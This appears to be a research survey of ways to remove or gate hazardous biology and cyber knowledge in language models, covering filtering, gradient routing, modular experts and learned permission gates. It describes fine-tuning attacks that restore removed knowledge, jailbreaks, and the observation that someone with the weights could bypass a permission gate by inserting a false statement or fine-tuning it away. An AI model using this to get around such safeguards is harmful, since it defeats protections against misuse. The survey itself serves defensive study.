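Data filtering is meant to avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the model from learning hazardous material in the first place. The best test so far is O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, which experimented with models of 6.9 billion weights.

Their filter had two stages. In the first, software searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text. This stage kept harmless documents in the training data even if they used blocked terms. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

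Training also had two phases: a main run on 500 billion tokens, then a final phase on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised text. The researchers compared two versions of the filter:

- The strong filter used only the blocklist and threw out everything it caught. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main run and 9.36% from the final phase.
- The weak filter did the same in the main run but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

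The full two-stage filter applied only to the last eleventh of the training data, so the durability results come mostly from a crude keyword search that discarded a lot of harmless text.

Both filters greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the biology that WMDP tests. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, disrupts activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking would have looked like the stronger safeguard on those multiple-choice scores alone.

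The order reversed once the researchers tampered with the models. They fine-tuned each one on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted the tampering throughout, by more than a factor of ten over the post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, as unrelated examples had undone RMU, but it left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to restore.

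The researchers found no loss of general ability outside biology. They tested 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, along with common sense, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. But the models were fairly weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP biology. A loss that appears only in highly capable models would not have shown up.

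O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 steps is a lot. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more for little extra money, which fits Maiwald and colleagues' estimate that undoing the filtering would cost under $100. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training data, and point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That figure may overstate the difficulty, because some of the money presumably paid experts to write and check questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the forget set consists of biology papers.

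The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding rewritten papers full of false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and often increased the models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

Filtering may not work equally well for everything. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies. Hazardous virology fits the first description fairly well. Software exploitation probably fits it less well, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which is common throughout the training data and which few developers would give up.

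### SGTM: confining the knowledge, then deleting it

A filter has to find nearly all the hazardous documents, because the model learns from any it misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates more mistakes. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, trains the model so that knowledge of the subject is concentrated there, and then deletes that part.

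The developer sorts the training data into three groups:

- Text that is clearly about the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that is clearly about something else passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Uncertain text, which is most of the data, trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

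Hazardous text in the uncertain group can change every weight, but the reserved weights absorb most of the hazardous knowledge once they have begun to specialise, because they then respond most strongly to such text even when it has no label. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left about 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, or 20%, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak shrank as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

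They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Restoring the model's original performance on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. This sevenfold difference is the result usually cited for SGTM, but RMU is a weak baseline. When a strict filter removed biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science from the training data, retraining also took 92 million tokens. When a filter removed only biology, it took 85 million.

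SGTM's main advantage over filtering is precision. It removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the neighbouring sciences, but it needs about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The models were far too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SGTM would remove a dangerous capability from a model large enough to have one.

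### Comparing the attack budgets

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They filtered medical documents out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Then, at regular intervals during pretraining, they ran a training step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. In their largest model, this made undoing the filtering take 20 times as much fine-tuning.

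The absolute numbers are much less impressive, and very different from those in the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Model size | What counts as recovery | Tokens of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Correct answers about hazardous biology | Filtering: still resisting at 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predicting biology articles as well as an unfiltered model | RMU: 13 million. Filtering: 85 to 92 million. SGTM: 92 million |
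| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | Filtering: 0.10 million. Filtering with RMU: 0.15 million. Filtering with suppression: 2.09 million |

Filtering looks about 3,000 times more durable in the first experiment than in the last. Much of that gap probably comes from how durability was measured. No model learns medicine from a hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of one book, but it could pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which would make their text much easier to predict. O'Brien and colleagues' questions are more relevant to misuse because they test knowledge of particular facts. Still, Glarou and Jaggi's result shows that "resistant to fine-tuning" has no fixed meaning, and even their best model lost its resistance after training on 0.01% as much text as was used in its pretraining.

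It is also unclear whether filtering becomes more effective in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model seems to stay roughly constant as the model and its training data grow. Both could be true, since a good filter may reduce a large model's ability in the subject more, even if each document it misses does as much damage as in a small model. These experiments all used models far smaller than the leading ones.

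### What removal costs

Removal takes the knowledge away from defenders too, including Glasswing's partners and the laboratory's virologists. It also harms related science. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine made answers to biology questions noticeably worse but hardly affected general performance. Adding suppression made the biology answers somewhat worse, and adding RMU made them much worse. They removed 20% of the training text, far more than a filter for dangerous virology should need. Even so, most of the damage is likely to fall on the nearest subjects, which for virology include immunology and vaccine research, and a test of general knowledge can miss it entirely.

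Better filters would reduce the damage, but someone has to decide what belongs in the forget set. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to solve this problem and used WMDP's definition of hazardous biology. Shilov and colleagues report that their classifier catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are targets. A stricter threshold would spare more harmless biology but let more hazardous text through. Some knowledge may not be in any document that a filter could reasonably remove. Xu and colleagues note that a model's facts and abilities may come from training records that nobody can identify, and a dangerous method could follow from several ordinary textbooks.

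*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that developers and governments can also use filtering methods to suppress whatever they dislike. Users of a filtered model may never find out what is missing, whereas users denied access under a tiered system at least know that an answer exists.

A developer also has to choose the filter before pretraining, when nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. If the filter misses an important subject, the developer can train the model again or fall back on unlearning, with all its weaknesses. Removing too much is easier to fix. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. The developer does have an advantage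 because it already holds the documents it removed, but fine-tuning is so cheap that this advantage probably comes much more from the data than from the computing cost.

With SGTM, the developer can postpone part of this decision. The developer must still choose the subject before training, but can keep a copy for cleared users with the knowledge intact.

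## Switching knowledge on and off inside one model

With SGTM, a developer can keep one copy of a model with knowledge of a hazardous subject and one without it. A provider dealing with several hazardous subjects and many kinds of customer needs more combinations. The middle position between gating and removal is to confine each subject to its own part of the model and load that part only for customers with the right clearance. The biosecurity laboratory would get the virology part, a cleared hacking team would get the software exploitation part, and the public would get neither.

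This would make the label on the weights manageable. Under Denning's rule, a model trained on everything takes such a high label that it can answer almost nobody. If each part learned only from its own subject, the label would depend on which parts the provider had loaded:

label(weights) = label(general part) ⊕ labels of the loaded subject parts

With the virology part loaded, the weights have the label (restricted, {virology}), so the laboratory's staff may receive the answers. Without it, the label is (public, {}). The provider could run the literature agent both with and without the virology part, and use the version without it to write the Friday summary, as long as that version hadn't read anything restricted.

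### Noninterference over training data

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a strict version of this idea requires. In its example, a company trains a coding assistant on its private code, but each engineer is allowed to see only some of the repositories. A model trained on all the code could reveal any of it to anyone, while one trained only on public code would be worse at the job.

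They divide the training data D into m security domains. A user's policy, a, lists the domains that the user may draw on. Let M(D, a, x) be the output of a model trained on D when a user with policy a enters the prompt x. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so "output" here means the probability of every possible answer. The model satisfies noninterference if

M(D, a, x) = M(D′, a, x) for every prompt x and all datasets D and D′ that agree on the domains in a.

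Goguen and Meseguer's test was to delete the protected commands and see whether a user could tell. The corresponding test for a model is to replace the forbidden documents with any others, train the model again and compare the answers. The laboratory has no cyber clearance, so every word in the answers it receives must have exactly the same probability whether the cyber documents describe real software flaws or contain cake recipes.

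The definition restricts the influence of documents, which isn't quite the same as restricting knowledge. The model may still reveal a flaw described in a restricted document if a permitted document describes it too.

The most obvious way to satisfy the definition is to train a separate model for each policy. A policy either includes or excludes each domain, so m domains give 2^m possible policies. Virology and cyber give four: neither, virology alone, cyber alone, and both. Ten domains give 1,024, and the 50 domains in one of Tiwari and colleagues' experiments give about 1.1 quadrillion.

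Their design needs only m small additions to one model, one for each domain. They start with a model trained on public data and freeze its weights. For each domain, they train a few extra layers, called an expert, on that domain's documents alone. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each expert had 14.1 million trainable weights and performed almost as well as fine-tuning all 117 million weights in the model. When a user sends a prompt, the system picks the most relevant experts from those the user's policy permits.

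### Why the gate must ignore forbidden domains

A model can leak information about a forbidden domain even when the experts for that domain are switched off. Many large models already contain experts and a router that learns during training which experts should handle each piece of text. Because the router learns from all the training data, even its choice between two permitted experts could reveal something about a forbidden domain. The step that combines the experts' answers can leak information in the same way.

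Tiwari and colleagues therefore built gates that don't learn from the full dataset. One of them uses a public language model to turn the user's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with a similar list for each permitted domain. It also favours domains with more training data, because their experts tend to be better:

score = similarity + λ × (samples in this domain ÷ samples in all permitted domains)

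Here λ sets how much the amount of data matters. The last term counts only samples from permitted domains, because if it also counted forbidden samples, adding a thousand secret reports would shrink the term for every permitted domain and could change their order.

A faster gate, meant for very large numbers of domains, seems not to meet the definition. It sorts all the domains into clusters in advance, then searches only the cluster closest to the user's text. The gate recalculates each cluster's centre from the permitted domains, but the grouping still depends on every domain. Changing a forbidden domain could therefore change which permitted domains share a cluster, and so which experts the gate selects. The slower gate avoids this problem and can handle tens of thousands of domains without a noticeable delay.

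To combine the experts, the system runs three of them and averages their predictions for the next token. An expert gets more weight if it has predicted the text well so far:

weight of expert j = P(text so far | expert j) ÷ sum of the same probability over the chosen experts

This needs no training, and forbidden experts never enter the sum.

### What the separation cost

Tiwari and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They used comments from 50 Reddit forums and treated each forum as a domain. When users could access all 50, the experts reduced GPT-2's perplexity by 38%, while ordinary fine-tuning on all the comments reduced it by 48%. The secure design kept about four fifths of the benefit. When users could access only one forum, the experts reduced perplexity by 11.5%. On 79 code repositories, the reduction was 44% to 62%, compared with about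 75% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The design added at most 1.9% to the time users waited, assuming three processors run the three experts in parallel. Running all three takes roughly three times as much computation.

The researchers removed access to the forum or repository that a piece of text came from while leaving many others available. The best improvement in perplexity fell by only about 8 points on Reddit and 4 points on Python code, because related experts made up for most of the loss. This is good for a company but less so for anyone trying to withhold hazardous knowledge, since experts in neighbouring sciences might supply part of what a missing virology expert would have provided. However, perplexity also reflects style and vocabulary, so this is weak evidence about dangerous details.

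The guarantee also depends on the frozen model being safe for everyone to use. An ordinary model trained on the web already contains a lot of knowledge about virology and hacking, so a provider would have to filter the model's training data before adding any experts.

A gated document store is a simpler alternative, though Tiwari and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. They argue that training is better for absorbing large amounts of material and learning a field's terminology, while long documents in the context add computation to every answer. Agents that can search and read for themselves have probably weakened this argument since 2024, but a virologist may still want a model that has learned the field.

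### How GRAM trains its modules

Tiwari and colleagues added experts to a finished model, whereas Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) build the separate parts during pretraining. Their method, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, is called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the team work at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the project. Training calculates an adjustment, called a gradient, for each weight. Gradient routing, which SGTM also uses, applies the adjustments from certain text only to certain weights.

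GRAM works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of neurons to every layer of the model for each hazardous subject. The groups for one subject together form its module. The developer also labels the training text by subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, the general weights make the prediction and learn from it. In some batches, the software also switches on a random module, which learns too. This gets the general weights used to working whether or not a module is present.
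3. When the model trains on virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every batch, but the general weights learn from only some of them. The other modules stay off.
4. At run time, the provider deletes or switches off the modules that a customer isn't cleared for.

The output of each layer's neurons is a simple sum:

output = general neurons(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

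where x is the input to those neurons and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules can therefore produce 16 different models from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

In GRAM, the provider switches modules on or off according to the customer's clearance, before the model sees any text. No router chooses modules by the subject of the question, so a cleverly worded prompt can't turn a module on.

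### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues use loss to measure how well their models predict text in each subject. Raw losses are hard to compare because a small improvement late in training takes much more computing than the same improvement early on. The researchers therefore convert each loss into an amount of training.

First they train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve, L(s), to its loss after s training steps. The inverse, L⁻¹, gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a particular loss. Then, for each subject,

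compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is close to 1 for the subjects a customer should have access to and much lower for the rest.

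Even a model that was never trained on a virology paper can predict much of one from grammar and general science, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology knowledge. The fairest standard for GRAM is therefore the ratio that data filtering achieves, rather than zero.

### GRAM compared with filtering, LoRA and unlearning

The first experiment used two million short children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four of the topics, including "Alien Encounters", had their own modules. The researchers compared GRAM with three other methods:

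- Data filtering, with a new model trained for each combination of topics.
- LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The researchers trained one adapter per topic on top of a frozen model that had never seen the four topics.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

They then fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the removed topics to see how much came back. The table gives compute ratios.

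| | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored almost the same as filtering in every column. LoRA had the lowest scores on removed topics, but it was also worse at stories in general. MaxEnt's effect almost disappeared after fine-tuning, much as RMU's did in earlier tests. Given an opening about a strange whirring noise outside a boy's home, GRAM wrote about an alien in the yard with the alien module on, and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

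In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. GRAM and LoRA both matched filtering closely, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

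The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 305 million to attack their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. Their result is therefore good evidence that GRAM behaves like filtering, but not that either method would stop a determined attacker who had the weights.

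GRAM had a clearer advantage over LoRA when several subjects were on at once. With all four modules active, GRAM predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module, even though it had never trained in that configuration. LoRA got worse in every subject when all four adapters were active. A customer cleared only for virology would notice little difference between the methods. However, the test may have been easy for LoRA because there was so little hazardous text that a small adapter could store the knowledge in it.

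In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. The researchers suspect that small models improve on virology papers mostly by learning general language, while larger ones learn more of the virology itself and so lose more when it is missing.

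These results are relative, and Roland and colleagues warn that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Resistance to fine-tuning also grows partly because the size of the attack is fixed. Half a million tokens is 1.3% of the virology text used to train the 800-million-parameter model, but only about 0.2% of that used for the largest one. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

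### When half the labels are missing

These experiments all assumed that every document had the right label, which is unrealistic for a web-sized collection. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so their general weights learned from any virology it contained. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained the whole model on it.

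| | Removed subjects | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | not given in figures comparable to the others |

GRAM's modules absorbed most of the unlabelled hazardous text, as SGTM's reserved weights did. But the researchers removed the labels at random. In practice, a labeller is most likely to miss unusual documents, such as a paper on another subject that includes a dangerous method, and a module may also absorb these least well. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question.

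### How strong the separation is

GRAM approximates filtering but doesn't satisfy noninterference, because hazardous text can affect the general weights in two ways. First, the general weights learn directly from 30% of the hazardous batches in the story experiment and 50% in the 800-million-parameter model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing these weights as frozen during hazardous text. Second, a random module is sometimes on while the general weights learn from general text, so what they learn then depends partly on what the module has already learned.

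A developer has to give up some separation to get a better model, or some model quality to get stronger separation. In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues varied how often the general weights learned from the four special topics. Going from never to always raised the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 for general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 for kept topics. For removed topics, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.89, or 0.97 after fine-tuning.

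The LoRA version, which is essentially Tiwari and colleagues' design, has the stronger guarantee if the labels are right. Its frozen general model never trains on hazardous text, and each adapter trains on only one hazardous subject, so training on a forbidden subject can't affect the answers. The guarantee is much weaker if many labels are missing, because the LoRA version treats unlabelled virology as permitted, and GRAM did better in that test. The choice between the two probably depends on how much a developer trusts its labels.

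Neither method is ready for the literature agent. Roland and colleagues tested only how well their models predict text, and they don't yet know how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. An agent needs a lot of that training, which could spread hazardous knowledge into the general weights or make those weights depend on a module. When Anthropic published the research in July 2026, it had not used GRAM in any production model and was unsure whether it ever would. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too closely tied to ordinary science for any method to separate.

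Modules also prevent misuse of stolen weights only if the thief doesn't get them too. A provider could store the modules separately and load them only on servers for cleared customers, so that a copy of the model taken from a public server would lack them. Modules don't prevent misuse by a customer who lied to get clearance.

### Removable experts for finished models

GRAM requires a developer to pretrain a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Unlike the experts in Tiwari and colleagues' work, these don't normally correspond to subjects.

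REX tries to move the hazardous knowledge into new experts:

1. In each layer, it finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most, compared with general text. It copies them as new experts and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model further. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the old ones and can't use the new ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
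3. It deletes the new experts and uses RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge left elsewhere.
4. It puts the new experts back for ordinary fine-tuning, then deletes them again to make the public version. Cleared users get the version that still has them.

The scores below are for Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion weights, on the biology part of WMDP. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material.

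| Version of the model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 |
| The same model with the new experts put back | 80.8 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned after the new experts were deleted | 63.0 |
| RMU alone, before fine-tuning | 44.1 |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3 |

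Putting the experts back restores nearly the whole score, so one model can serve both kinds of customer. But deleting the experts removes only about a third of the original model's lead over random guessing. Most of the remaining drop comes from RMU, which is known to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the score of 42.8%, much better than RMU's 78.3%. The developer gets this result by fine-tuning the model before the final deletion. An attacker who downloads the public version can only fine-tune what is left, without the new experts, so 63.0% is the more relevant figure. The training text contained no life-science material, so much of that recovery must come from biology that was still in the weights. REX is therefore useful for a developer that wants to keep improving a model without restoring its hazardous knowledge, but it offers much less protection once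 the weights are public.

The deletion and clean-up also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models Jin and colleagues tested, more than half of the loss was in biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of the questions.

### Gates that the model learns

Some researchers leave the knowledge in shared weights and train the model itself to check for permission. In *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the permission is a secret key of ten random tokens placed in the system prompt.

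The researchers fine-tune the model to prefer a full answer when the key is present and a refusal when it isn't. Attackers use the same technique to plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that changes a model's behaviour.

The method worked well in ordinary use. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 99.8% of the time when the protected subject was medicine, and its general abilities hardly changed. But the security test was much too easy. The researchers tried ten random keys each of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and the model refused every time. Nobody would expect to guess ten random tokens, and the test didn't include jailbreaks or fine-tuning, which are the usual ways around a refusal.

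Like other text credentials, the key works for anyone who has it. An agent would carry the key in its context, and hidden instructions in a preprint might cause the agent to reveal it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked keys are a risk and that their single fixed key is hard to update. The key also allows only two levels of access, so it could not unlock virology knowledge without also unlocking cyber knowledge.

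*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the key with readable permission labels. The provider's software puts the user's permissions in the system prompt. Before answering, the model writes which permission the question requires, which the user has, and whether they match. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples with the right permission, the wrong one and none.

The tests on WMDP treated biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as separate permissions. Llama 3.1 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly for a cleared user, compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. When users had the wrong permission, jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time on any of the three models. When users had no permission at all, up to 9.1% of attacks succeeded on the smallest model. The gap in accuracy was larger with finer divisions. With MMLU's 57 subjects as separate permissions,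 Llama 3.1 scored 62.9%, compared with 69.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

These results are much stronger than SudoLM's because they include real jailbreaks. SudoLM often failed against the same attacks, but the researchers tested it with readable labels instead of a secret key, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original design.

The written check controls the answer. When the researchers inserted a false statement that the user lacked permission, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. Someone with the weights might therefore defeat the gate by inserting a false statement that the permissions match. They could also fine-tune the check away, since the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights. A learned gate may be a useful extra safeguard on a provider's own servers, but a provider that relies on it depends on the model to apply the access policy to its own answers.

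## Whether an agent can regain knowledge its model lacks

A model trained on filtered data, or one with its virology module deleted, may have little hazardous knowledge in its weights. But an agent running on that model can still search, read and reason, so it may recover some of the knowledge while it works. Whether removal is worthwhile for agents depends largely on how easily they can do this.

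### Giving filtered models the missing text

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the abstracts of biology papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions so that experts could answer them without the abstract, while non-experts would find them hard without it and trivial with it. The filtered model scored close to random guessing without the abstract, but when given it, scored nearly as well as the model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because models do best when they can combine knowledge in their weights with the text they are given.

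The test was easy for the filtered models in two ways. Each question came with the right abstract and nothing misleading, whereas an agent has to find the paper first. Looking up an answer in a short passage is also much easier than turning a dozen papers into a working plan. But these were small models with no training in following instructions, and a current agent reads far better.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them much less likely to answer correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. If a provider gave cleared virologists a restricted document store, a model with this safeguard would be unable to use the documents. The provider would probably need to give them a separate copy of the model without circuit breaking.

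No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested held up when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract, probably because fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking and the abstract supplies what the filter left out. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so even filtering and circuit breaking together offer little protection against someone who already has the relevant papers.

### The argument that removal can't be enough

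Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues had argued a year earlier, in *UnUnlearning* (2024), that removal would run into this problem. Through in-context learning, language models can do a new task from a description or examples in the prompt. A user can therefore put removed knowledge back through the context, which the paper calls "ununlearning".

The paper's main example uses animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still understands cats, size and stripes, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" as well, and the model would then have trouble with zebras.

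If M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X is a set of questions about the removed subject, the claim is that some prompt exists for which

M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

A better unlearning method would not help, because the argument applies equally to a model that never saw the word "tiger". Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, however well they have removed the knowledge. They admit that filters have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context the filter lacks, and an attacker may learn from a refusal which material is dangerous.

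The paper contains no experiments, and its example, knowledge of tigers, is unusually easy to restore. Its argument applies to a real removal only if the user or agent can obtain the missing text and the model can use it.

### Finding the text and using it

The missing text is often still available online, because filters like the one O'Brien and colleagues used remove web documents only from the training data. The exceptions are material that publishers have since withdrawn and material that was never public, such as the restricted reports in the literature agent's document store. A filtered model might also search badly at first because it doesn't know the field's terms, although it would learn many of them from a review article.

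It is less certain whether the model can use the text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) tested an extreme case, using models trained almost entirely on text from before 1931. The models saw examples of Python programs and had 100 attempts at writing a new program for each problem. They solved only problems that needed either a single line of code, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. One model, shown a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better.

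This suggests that a few examples can't replace a whole missing field. But the largest of these models had only 13 billion weights, and they lacked everything written about computers. A model filtered for dangerous virology would still know most of biology. The old-text models also improved slowly with scale. A large filtered model would probably make much better use of a virology paper than the old-text models made of Python.

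*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested a related ability, which is learning an unfamiliar structure from context and then using it in a new task. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models did not fully solve the task, though many of them did markedly better than open models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are now well behind the leading models, so their failures are weak evidence that a current agent would fail.

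### Inference from scattered training data

A model may not need to search for a missing fact if the documents left in its training data imply it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and an unnamed city labelled "City 50337". A typical training example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney. No example gave the city's real name or country, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it.

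After training the models, the researchers asked them what City 50337 was and what people commonly eat there. The models could often work out that it was Paris without having any of the distances in the context or writing out their reasoning. In other tasks, models trained only on the results of coin flips could say whether a coin was biased, and models trained on inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could sometimes write its definition.

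GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, but their performance was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some functions at all. The city task is also easier than recovering a filtered fact, because the model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to work out that the new name referred to it. A model trained without a dangerous method has no knowledge of it to connect to. The function task is closer to that situation because the model had to construct the answer, but the functions were simple, such as dividing by three and rounding down.

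Later work found similar inferences in newer models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), after learning facts about invented chatbots, GPT-4o could infer which one had produced a set of example replies, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave more generally as if it were in the 19th century. These results make it more plausible that larger models draw conclusions not stated in their training data, but the conclusions were mostly about identities and behaviour, which are much simpler than a laboratory method.

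There is some evidence from biology, though not from language agents. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that, in some cases, filtered biological models still had hazardous knowledge. These models learn patterns in biological sequences, so related sequences may well reveal what the filter was meant to hide. Ordinary biology papers may reveal less about a particular dangerous experiment.

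What a model infers during training is harder to detect than what an agent reads. The provider can inspect the text of a paper the agent reads, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* notes that fairly simple classifiers can flag some harmful inputs. But no document contains a conclusion that the model pieced together during training, so a tester can find it only by asking the right question.

### Rederiving a missing result

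A capable agent might also work out a missing result by deliberate reasoning. How far this can go depends on the kind of fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model can't deduce an arbitrary fact it has never seen, but it can work out a systematic one, such as that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, without having seen those numbers together.

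Hazardous knowledge includes both arbitrary facts and facts that a model can work out. The mutations that appeared in a particular experiment are close to arbitrary, because biologists can't yet calculate most such results. A flaw in a program follows from its source code, so a model that understands programming can find it without having read about it. Project Glasswing is good evidence of this, since its partners used Anthropic's models to find flaws that nobody had reported. Filtering out reports of known flaws would therefore leave much of a model's hacking ability intact.

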